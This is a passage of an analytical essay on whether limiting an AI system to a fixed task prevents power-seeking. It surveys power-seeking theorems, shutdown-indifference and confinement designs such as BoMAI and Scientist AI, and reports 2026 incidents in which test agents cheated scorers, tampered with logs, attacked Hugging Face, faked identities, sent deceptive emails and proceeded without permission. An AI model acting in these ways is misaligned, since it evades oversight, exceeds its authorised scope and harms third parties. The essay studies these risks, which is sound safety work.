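Betley and colleagues' examples fit both "write insecure code" and "be the kind of assistant that harms its users", just as the training levels in CoinRun fit both getting the coin and moving right. When the user asks for insecure code as teaching material, the examples fit a harmful assistant less well.

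The size of the effect varies greatly between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and dangerous advice, and excluded test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. They calculated the shift as (r′ − r) / (1 − r), where r is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5 because it covers half the distance to the maximum rate of 1.

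The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Fine-tuning on harmless answers to the same prompts had almost no effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions from the original research, but they did become more discriminatory. A short test can therefore miss a change in behaviour, and the best-known example of emergent misalignment does not reproduce equally well in every model.

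Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once and used other language models to judge the answers. Ministral's high misalignment figure may partly reflect lost ability, since the model's scores on capability tests also fell by almost 7 percentage points. Qwen's low figure may be due more to the fine-tuning method, which left much of that model's unusual architecture unchanged, than to any special resistance to misalignment.

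These models have also less clearly acquired a new goal than the CoinRun agent, which consistently headed for one place. A language model that recommends robbing a bank in one conversation and praises a dictator in another may not be working towards any particular outcome. It may have become more likely to answer as a malicious character would, which could be harmful even without a stable final goal.

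### When a task limits what a system can do

A bank might have two assistants that answer customers' questions about their accounts. One chooses from 50 fixed replies, and the other is a language model that the bank has fine-tuned. Both have the same task, but only the first is incapable of anything else. The language model learned about chemistry, law and programming before it was fine-tuned, and it probably keeps much of that knowledge. Wang and colleagues' insecure-code model must likewise have kept most of what it needed to behave well, because 200 examples would be far too few to teach good behaviour from scratch.

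A task limits what a system can do if designers built the system's inputs, outputs and training around that task alone, as they did for each version of AlphaZero. If the system learned other things first, or if the task itself requires wide abilities, the task may limit only what people have asked the system to do. If Silver and colleagues are right, a successful pebble collector, whose only task is to pick up stones, could also negotiate, drive and run a company.

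The range of a system's abilities also affects how much harm a mistaken goal can do. When the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right, it only missed some coins. A pebble collector that had learned the wrong goal could pursue it with vehicles, money and employees.

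## Whether a fixed task keeps a system's actions within bounds

A chess engine that had learned the wrong goal could do little about it except play strange moves. That is why confinement looks like a safeguard, and the argument for it is short:

1. A system can do harm through an unexpected action only if it considers options outside its task.
2. A confined system considers no options outside its task.
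3. A confined system therefore cannot do harm in this way.

The second premise is true of a system that lacks a concept or an option, because the system cannot choose an action it never compares with the others. A system that lacks only a motive still considers the outside action, so the premise is false in that case. An outside barrier doesn't make the premise true either. A program without the password to a warehouse's settings may still work out that changing them would help, and it will change them if someone leaves the password in a file it can read.

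The first premise is false as stated, because a system can do unexpected harm without leaving its task. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes two examples. One agent learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where they were plentiful, then destroyed the forest in new environments. Another earned more reward the fewer unwatered tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head.

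A system can even cause harm because it lacks a concept. A route planner with no concept of a school may send lorries past one just as the children are leaving. Its designers could make it safer by adding information about schools, but that would also widen what it can represent.

The breadth of the task matters too. An assistant that answers emails only produces text, but text can persuade someone to transfer money, and a computer can run it as a program. A weaker version of the argument is still correct, since a system cannot deliberately use a means it never considers. How much safety this provides depends on how many means it still considers.

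### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008) argues that, without special precautions, even a robot whose only goal is to play good chess would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on. Omohundro reduces this part of the argument to one conditional sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

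The other steps have the same form. The robot needs computing power to choose its moves, and Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, adds that the robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it would develop subgoals of getting more of both. Copies of the robot could keep playing if someone destroyed the original, and they would be safer far apart.

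The robot's goal of playing chess stays the same. It adds instrumental goals, each of which is a way to play better chess or more of it. If it lost the goal of playing chess, it would have less reason to protect its power supply. The danger therefore comes from combining a fixed goal with a wide choice of means, and committing the robot more firmly to chess would increase that danger.

The goal *play good chess* also gives no weight to anything except chess. Suppose the robot could improve its results slightly by studying its old games, or much more by taking over a neighbour's computer. A person would see the theft as a reason against the second plan. The robot will do so only if its designers gave it some other goal or rule that counts against theft.

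Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post on a research project's blog, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, the game of chess. More computing power would help the program search that space, but not leave it. The post concludes that Omohundro's scenario is impossible by definition.

This is a good objection to anyone who fears today's chess engines. Müller and Cannon ask how such an engine would get off the board, and the answer is that it wouldn't. But that is because of how the engine is designed, not because of what "winning at chess" means. If someone gave a robot with arms and an internet connection the goal of winning, its search through possible actions could include unplugging the opponent. The post accepts this point, saying that designers who teach chess to a military drone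 that can identify and kill combatants should not be surprised when the drone kills its opponent.

Omohundro and his critic disagree mainly because they are discussing different machines. Omohundro's robot must be able to represent its own off switch and influence whether it is used. His argument shows what such a robot would have reason to do, but not that improving a chess engine would produce one.

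### Counting the goals that favour staying alive

Omohundro's argument is about one goal, while Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider what would happen across many goals. They use a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three possible endings, in which the character dies at once, eats a cherry or eats an apple. The character must avoid a nearby ghost to reach either fruit.

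Suppose the agent gives the endings values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and always goes for the highest. There are six possible orders:

| Value of dying | Value of the cherry | Value of the apple | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Dies |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Dies |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survives |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survives |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survives |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survives |

Survival itself has no value in any of the orders, but the agent survives in four of the six cases because staying alive leads to more of the possible endings.

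Turner and Tadepalli prove a more general result about decision-makers that are *retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing some setting can redirect them from one set of outcomes to another. The setting might be a reward function or just a number on a dial. For each family of settings that are rearrangements of one another, the theorem requires n ways of rearranging them that meet these conditions:

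- Each rearrangement turns any setting that favours dying into one that favours surviving.
- The new settings are ones the decision-maker could actually have.
- The new settings are all different from one another.

At least n times as many settings in each family then favour surviving as favour dying. In the table, n is 2. The first and second rows each become a surviving case if dying swaps values with either the cherry or the apple.

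The theorem doesn't require the decision-maker to be a perfect maximiser. If a program has a dial numbered from 1 to 6 and dies only when the dial is at 1, it survives at five of the six settings. But a program that dies at every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

A fixed task does not exempt a system in the same way, because retargetability is a property of the process that produces a system, not of the finished system that might seek power. AlphaZero's designers could have used the same training method to make it lose, so the method is retargetable even though the finished player is not. People are safe from AlphaZero because all its possible outcomes are chess positions, and the theorem counts only outcomes a system can bring about.

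A fixed task may keep a system within bounds only because the system lacks skill. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. DQN, the learning program that also played Frostbite, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no reward for treasure elsewhere can get it to leave. A better explorer might learn to reach three more rooms and bring back a sword. If its reward favoured the key in the first room, its designers could get it to leave by swapping the rewards for the key and the sword. DQN's designers therefore cannot rely on it staying in the first room as they improve it.

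Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that can teach many tasks. They conclude that sufficiently advanced methods will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. They add that the theorem is not worrying when an agent's interests match people's, since such an agent might avoid shutdown for good reasons. They also say the theorem does not apply to some decision-makers, which are either not retargetable at all or retargetable only over their immediate actions.

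The video game Montezuma's Revenge shows why that last case is different. The player starts with five possible actions, one of which is climbing down a ladder. If an agent's settings assign a value to each action, four times as many settings give the highest value to one of the other four actions as to climbing down. This would be true even if climbing down were the only way to survive, so the same kind of counting can lead to the prediction that most agents will die.

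### What random desires would favour

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is much less alarmed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Like Tarsney, he asks what an observer who knows nothing else about her could predict.

If Sia makes a single choice between two options, then as far as the observer can tell, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would bring her enormous resources. Gallow proves that if she has three options, and no two could lead to exactly the same state of the world, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being her choice, so none can have more than a 50 per cent chance.

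Gallow does find three biases, the first of which is towards choices that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can choose one act with a certain result or either of two acts that each have an even chance of two results, and no two acts share a result. If the values of the results are independent draws from the same bell curve, she has about a 37 per cent chance of choosing the certain act and a 32 per cent chance of choosing each of the others. An average of two random values is usually less extreme than a single value, so a gamble is less likely than the certain act to be either the best option or the worst.

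The second bias is towards preserving Sia's desires, and the third is towards acts that give her more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. If Sia is a new and disruptive presence in the world, protecting her own life might leave more to chance than ending it.

The Pac-Man example fits Gallow's third bias, because avoiding the ghost leaves the agent with two endings to choose from. So his results do not contradict Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, but he disagrees with them about how it relates to power. In Pac-Man, survival keeps more options open because dying leads to only one outcome, but real decisions may not be structured so simply.

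Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, collecting resources would delay the delivery. Omohundro's robot is different because its goal has no natural end point, and more computing power could always improve its play a little.

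Drawing desires at random is a strange way to model a system that engineers have trained for a particular task. Gallow notes that training may make a desire to do the task more likely than other desires, but sets this aside for the sake of argument. His results therefore work better as a reply to the claim that we should expect an agent to seek power if we don't know its goals than as a forecast of what trained systems will do.

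### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad also thinks that the usefulness of power is not enough to show that power-seeking AI threatens humanity. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Someone making the argument has to show that many agents would pursue power so strongly that they would permanently disempower everyone else, which is a much stronger claim than that many agents would keep some options open.

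In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad says that Turner and Tadepalli's theorem supports only the claim that agents pursue options and avoid shutdown. His more detailed criticisms concern a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues about agents that maximise reward, but they also affect Turner and Tadepalli's later theorem because it uses the same kind of counting.

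Thorstad's Dreamland problem replaces the single "shut down" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If the network is large enough, the agent does best by going there under most arrangements of its rewards. In the Pac-Man example, replacing death with three dreams would make five endings. If each is equally likely to have the highest value, the agent would choose a dream 60 per cent of the time, whereas in the original example it would choose death a third of the time.

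Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but that would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they could reply that an intelligent agent would see that the dreams are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it means giving up the assumption that every rearrangement of values deserves equal weight. The objection works because there is no neutral way to divide the world into outcomes. Someone who knows how a particular system values outcomes can avoid the problem, but no longer needs to count the outcomes.

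Thorstad also argues that an agent's behaviour does not depend on what it would do if someone shuffled its values. He gives a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. One shuffled version of him has those values reversed, but he could not easily have become that person. Listing more crimes he might have committed adds more bad versions without making any of them more likely.

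The same is true of trained systems, because designers choose rewards for a purpose. But the choice of reward doesn't fully determine the goal a system learns. The CoinRun agent, for example, ignored the coin it was meant to pursue. Researchers need evidence from training to estimate how often it will produce a dangerous goal, and neither the theorem nor its critics' arguments can replace that evidence.

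Thorstad expects language models to make fewer mistakes of this kind because they understand instructions and morality better than simple game-playing agents do. He tested GPT-4o with a scenario of Stuart Russell's, telling it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asking whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise what is wrong with such a plan, but a model that answers a hypothetical question correctly could still take a forbidden shortcut when carrying out a real task.

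### Winning without playing better

In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues gave language models the task of beating a chess engine, and some of them sometimes tampered with the game. AlphaZero could not do this, because tampering isn't one of its 4,672 candidate moves. The language models had the same task but could consider ways of winning that were not chess moves.

A model that tampers with a chess game may still be trying to win, but its goal may be to get the computer to record a win, however that happens. Altering the position achieves that goal, though it does not count as winning at chess. The goal differs slightly from the one users had in mind, and the difference becomes visible because the model has a wide choice of means.

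In many tests of hacking ability, an agent has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs such tests, says they require models to hack, but only within a defined scope and under rules that limit the intended solution. The agent therefore needs skills that would also let it act outside that scope, and the task gives it a reason to use them.

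### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 took part in the attack.

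The main source on the agents' motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

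METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. If so, this looks much more like a wider range of methods than a new goal. The agents were still trying to score well on the test, but had moved from solving its exercises to influencing its scorer. As in the chess study, they may have been pursuing the score for its own sake, which is not quite what the test's designers intended.

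At least one agent considered the attack and stayed out of it. In reasoning quoted in a LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the agent suspected that another agent had uploaded harmful datasets to Hugging Face, and called this malicious. It understood the attack and could have taken part, so it stayed out because it lacked a motive. Evidently, not all agents in much the same position weighed the attack the same way.

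The evidence about the agents' motives has limits. Researchers inferred the motives largely from the agents' records, and noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The LessWrong comment also criticises OpenAI's restrictive terms of access. METR says that, except where its report states otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

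The motives also do not explain how the agents came to have them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to determine, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse under different circumstances.

### Actions against real people

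Later that month, AISI challenged language models to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. OpenAI says the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. Scientific American reports that AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the test's scope across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

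Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AI agents created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, tried to manipulate the people who maintain projects there, and sent deceptive emails. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get a real maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

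About 8 per cent of the runs included at least one such action, but that figure combines seven models with very different records and comes from a single challenge. AISI's researchers also traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so the actions are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break through a barrier. They also had enough information about their task's limits. Their instructions were meant to keep them within bounds but failed to do so in those ten runs.

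Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. The term fits a system that pursues its assigned aim by unacceptable means. That is the most natural explanation here, since a model trying to find a flag has no obvious reason to get a stranger on GitHub to accept its code except as a way to find the flag. But AISI was still investigating when it published its account, and it might yet find evidence of some other aim in a transcript.

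In a separate case, Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models, mistakenly gave them internet access during an exercise with a fictional company as the target. According to Axios, the models broke into a real website with the same name. They may have been trying to follow their instructions exactly, and their actions could have been what the task called for, except that the target was real.

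### Whether newer models stay within scope

In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it considers better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the model is better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what such results reveal, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test than when it does real work.

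Independent tests were less reassuring. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI's own system card, which covers the model's abilities and risks, describes outside evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on people who maintain open-source software. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victims rely on.

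According to Socket, Astra also created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission and carried on without receiving it. In those runs, it seems to have recognised that the action might need permission. Its confinement depended only on whether the lack of approval outweighed its reasons to continue, not on a missing concept or option. The attacks may again have been means to an assigned end, though Socket's account does not establish a motive.

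Comparing models by their completed attacks measures skill as well as willingness, although the distinction would matter little to the victim of a successful attack. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 40 per cent of runs, but one succeeds in 75 per cent of its attempts and the other in only 15 per cent. The first will complete an attack in 30 per cent of all runs and the second in 6 per cent, even though they are equally willing to leave their tasks.

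OpenAI's simulation and the independent tests may not conflict, because they put Astra in different situations. Attacking someone else's software would probably rarely help with most coding tasks, so a model could have a good record on 54,000 of them and still go out of bounds when an attack looked useful.

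## Systems kept to a task by design

The models in AISI's tests could have done many things besides their tasks, and their instructions and training did not always keep them to those tasks. Several researchers have proposed building the limit into the system itself by narrowing what it works on, shortening the period its goal covers, making it indifferent to a particular event, or giving it no goals at all.

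### Services with bounded tasks

Drexler (2019) observes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that studies of superintelligence usually treat AI as the mind of a rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He starts instead from how people produce AI systems and what those systems do, which is mostly perform tasks. He calls his alternative Comprehensive AI Services.

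According to the Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. To make one, researchers choose a problem, define a search space, formulate an objective and use an optimisation technique to find a system that does well on that objective. AlphaZero's designers did much the same. A contract-translation service built this way would search only among translations, so it could not choose to do any other task and might have no concept of one.

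No single service has to be general, because people can always make more of them. In his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler reasons that research and development is a collection of tasks, which people can automate like any others. He concludes that "automated service development is general intelligence". If a hospital needed a program to read a new kind of scan, a development service could gather examples, train the program and test it, without anyone building one system that can do everything.

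The development service is the weak point. It would have to represent a great many tasks to build programs for hospitals, banks and farms, so it could not be confined by lacking those concepts. Its limits would have to come from each job's budget, deadline and specification. If other software enforces these limits, they are external barriers, which fail if the service finds a way around them or if someone sets them too generously.

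Users could also connect bounded services into an unbounded system. For example, a planning service proposes a step, a coding service carries it out, and a few lines of ordinary code send the result back to the planner, so the loop continues even though each service stops when its job is done.

### Task-directed AI

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of many narrow systems. The AGI would follow a series of human orders, each of which it could complete with limited effort and resources. Bostrom calls this kind of system a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. A genie can ask its user questions before and during a task, though this helps only if it recognises that something is ambiguous.

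A genie might know as much about the world as Bostrom's paperclip maker, but it should have no motive to continue once the job is done, or to put in more effort than the job needs. This is hard to arrange. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, uses the example of a system that can paint all cars pink without turning everything it could ever affect into pink cars.

An order to make as many pink cars as possible has no end. But a finite order can be just as open-ended if the system tries to be as certain as possible of success. Suppose someone tells it to paint the 40 cars in a car park pink. After one coat, it is 99 per cent sure that all 40 are pink. It could become 99.9 per cent sure by checking them again, and a little surer still by guarding the car park for ever against anyone who might repaint them.

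The designers could tell the system to accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. It would then have no reason to prefer guarding the car park, but also no reason to reject that plan, which meets the threshold too. To exclude it, the designers would need a separate limit on effort or side effects, and the system would have to measure effort and side effects the same way the designers do. If it counted only paint and electricity, it might choose a plan that wasted a hundred people's time.

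The design relies on users to choose the tasks, so even a good limit on effort would not help if the task itself were harmful.

### Indifference to a chosen event

Designers can also leave an agent's task alone and change how a particular event affects its choices. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, present methods with three aims:

- The agent's reward depends on an event, but the agent has no motive to change how likely the event is.
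- The agent behaves as if a certain event could never happen, which they call "effective disbelief".
- The agent moves from one reward function to another, and until then acts as if it did not expect the change.

For example, a delivery robot might receive a reward of 10 for finishing its round and nothing if someone switches it off, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening. The robot can disable the switch, but doing so reduces its reward by 1.

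| How the robot treats shutdown | Expected reward if it leaves the switch alone | Expected reward if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| As a loss | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| As something that will not happen | 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| As an event that pays compensation of 10 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Only the first robot disables its switch. The second may know exactly how the switch works and how likely people are to use it, but it has no motive to disable it, and higher stakes would not give it one. If the round were worth 1,000, the first robot would have far more reason to disable the switch (999 against 800), but the second would expect 1,000 from leaving it alone and 999 from disabling it, so it would still leave it alone. Effective disbelief therefore keeps working at high stakes, as an inability would, while the penalty in the route-planning example does not.

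The drawback is that the second robot won't prepare for shutdown. If it could spend 0.5 on parking safely in case someone switched it off, it would save the money, and a shutdown might then leave it in the middle of a road.

The third robot illustrates utility indifference, in which an agent that is shut down receives the reward it would otherwise have expected. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that the result depends on how designers calculate this compensation. In a naive version, they base it on what the agent expects once it has reached the place where someone can press the shutdown button. Suppose the robot expects a reward of 6 if it goes down a corridor with a button, and 7 if it takes a route that avoids it. Compensation of 6 makes the robot indifferent to the button once it is in the corridor, but it takes the other route, so nobody can press the button. If the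 reward for the other route were only 5, the robot would use the corridor.

The paper suggests basing the compensation on what the agent would earn by avoiding shutdown, which is 7 here. A robot certain that someone would press the button would then gain nothing from the other route. The paper also reports that its version of utility indifference did not make agents pass their shutdown properties on to agents they created, so a robot indifferent to its own switch might build a helper without one.

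Indifference covers only the events that designers choose, so a robot made indifferent to its off switch may still protect its power cable. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that their methods work even when people don't fully understand what the agent's reward implies. This is a considerable advantage, but the methods act on the reward, and a trained system may pursue something other than that reward. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching a coin but learned to run to the right, so compensating it with the coin's value would not have made it indifferent to a wall in its way.

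### An agent that works one episode at a time

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter tried to design an agent with no incentive to gain power over the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI learns to earn reward, so if the operator gives high reward only for doing a task well, it must learn to do that task, whatever the task is. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room.

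The reasoning behind the design is roughly this:

1. BoMAI chooses actions only for the reward they bring in the current episode.
2. Because the room is sealed, BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator.
3. The operator can act on the outside world only after leaving the room, which ends the episode.
4. Nothing that BoMAI causes outside can therefore affect its reward in the current episode.
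5. So BoMAI has no reason to seek power outside.

Suppose BoMAI can get a reward of 0.8 in each episode by answering a question well. It could instead use part of one episode to persuade the operator to buy it more computers, which would lower its reward to 0.7 in that episode but raise it to 1 in each of the next 100. An agent that maximized its total reward over all 101 episodes would choose the computers, because its total would be 100.7 rather than 80.8. BoMAI considers only its reward in the current episode, so it answers the question.

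A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), presents BoMAI as an exception to instrumental convergence. BoMAI may understand what money and influence could do, so it is not confined by ignorance. The sealed room is an outside barrier, and the short episode removes the motive to get past it. Each of these safeguards depends on the other. If the room had an internet connection, BoMAI might be able to seize something useful before the episode ended, much as the agents that attacked Hugging Face went after information about their scorer. If BoMAI valued later episodes, it would have a reason to recruit the operator.

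The design does not stop BoMAI from flattering or misleading the operator to get a higher reward, or guarantee that BoMAI's advice is safe to follow. Although BoMAI would have no reason to aim at a disaster next week, it would have reason to avoid one only if the operator noticed the danger before giving the reward.

The result also holds only in the limit, as the agent learns. Before then, BoMAI might wrongly predict that events outside the room could raise its current reward, and act on that prediction. Like AIXI's algorithm, BoMAI's is well defined but intractable. Its designers hope that practical systems could one day use the same features, after a proper analysis.

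### A predictor without goals

BoMAI still has a goal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system that has none, which they call Scientist AI. They argue that agency rests on three pillars:

- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- Affordances are the actions available to a system, and so its means of changing the world.
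- Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others.

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world) to escape human control and cause a catastrophe, so eliminating any one of them would prevent most dangers of this kind. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. A chess program has a goal but little knowledge and few affordances. Bengio and colleagues think that narrow agents such as self-driving cars might be safe to operate, though they warn that narrow systems could collude.

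The claim is harder to apply because all three pillars come in degrees. Designers can reduce a system's means of acting but not eliminate them, since even a system that only answers questions can influence the people who read its answers. Bengio and colleagues accept that agency is a matter of degree, so they restrict a system's means of acting as well as its goal-directedness. The claim also leaves out misuse, since a system with no goals could still explain to a terrorist how to make a weapon.

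Scientist AI has two parts. One proposes theories that might explain the available data and gives each a probability, and the other uses the theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. If two equally probable theories put the risk that a drug will harm a patient at 90 per cent and zero, the system should report 45 per cent, not pick one theory and sound certain. Each question has one correct probability, given the data and the system's starting assumptions, so the system can choose an answer for its effect on the reader only to the extent that its estimates are inexact.

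Such a system could represent almost any task and predict how an agent would carry it out, but it should have no motive to carry out any task itself. It also has no option to do anything except report a probability, just as AlphaZero, when playing chess, has no option to act outside the game.

The simplest way to defeat this design is to build an agent around the predictor. A user could ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. Predictions can also influence events without an agent, as when a forecast affects an election. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system to predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence. They would also use a second copy of the system to block answers that are too likely to cause harm.

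### The safety argument of 2026

A predictor might also develop unintended goals during training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that this is very unlikely under certain conditions.

One condition is that Scientist AI would treat most text in its data as evidence that someone made a claim. A language model instead learns to continue text, so it may learn to imitate the aims of the people who wrote it. If a Flat Earth website says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, Scientist AI's data would record that the website said so, and the system would have to estimate whether it was true.

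Another condition is that training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, so manipulating its users would give it no advantage in training.

Their main theorem is that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. They group all possible predictors by how well each one meets the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. C is how many times larger training can make that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C were 100 million, it could be as high as 10 per cent.

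Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because they consider only harms that need large or numerous errors. Suppose a harmful plan would succeed only if the predictor wrongly rated 20 steps as safe. If it made each mistake one time in ten, independently of the others, it would make all 20 with probability 10<sup>−20</sup>. But the mistakes may share a cause. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, a single change in its general tendencies affected its answers on many subjects. The comparison is imperfect, because Scientist AI would not start from a model trained to predict human text. Bengio and colleagues reply that, whatever causes the errors, the pattern needed for serious harm remains rare and honest training does not favour it.

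That reply is plausible, but they argue for low values of C and R without measuring either in a working system. They say what the program that sorts claims from facts must do, but don't give a complete algorithm. The argument also leaves out misuse, mistakes from too little data, and the safety of any agent that uses the predictor as a part.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They would start as external guardrails for other AI systems, estimating whether an action could cause harm and blocking it if the risk was too high. According to the 2025 paper, a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards, so each improvement in agents would require a matching improvement in the guardrail.

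### Whether tools can compete with agents

Even if these designs work, people may not choose them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that systems limited to informing people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than systems that act for themselves.

A program that needs one minute for each of 100 steps can finish in 100 minutes. If a person has to spend ten minutes approving each step, the same job takes more than 18 hours. A company whose competitors have dropped the approvals will be under pressure to drop them too.

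The argument that agents will be more intelligent is that thinking well involves choosing actions, such as which source to read next, which experiment would be most informative and when to stop calculating. A system that can try things and learn from the results should get better at these choices. This is a good reason to expect agents to have some advantage, but it does not show how large the advantage is, since language models acquired much of their ability just by predicting text.

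*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that developers who want docile tools won't necessarily get them, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. It also notes that AI companies are deliberately building agents because their customers want them.

A tool might even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of an owner who asks a tool for the best plan that the owner's money, energy and influence allow. The owner's most powerful resource may be the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool could reach this recommendation just by comparing plans accurately, without wanting anything, despite the paper's title. The owner could ask it to leave out such plans, but would then knowingly accept a worse one.

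Drexler does not deny that people will build agents, but in a passage quoted on the EA Forum he calls them "a class of service-providing products" and not "a natural or necessary engine of progress in themselves". According to *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he has also written that he assumes concerns about agents are important. He therefore answers the cost argument by saying that AI can keep improving through automated research tasks, without one agent in charge of the whole process.

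This is a good answer to the claim that advanced AI must be an agent, but it is less helpful in addressing competition between companies. A laboratory could divide its research into bounded tasks and have people decide how to combine the results, but those decisions take time. If it automated those decisions too, it would have built something close to the loop of services that never stops. Whether the slower arrangement survives depends on how much slower it is and on whether customers or laws make the extra safety worth the delay.

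### Assistants trained to stay within scope

Most assistants now on sale use none of these designs. They can consider many tasks other than the one assigned, and developers rely mainly on training, backed by barriers such as network restrictions, to keep them on the assigned task.

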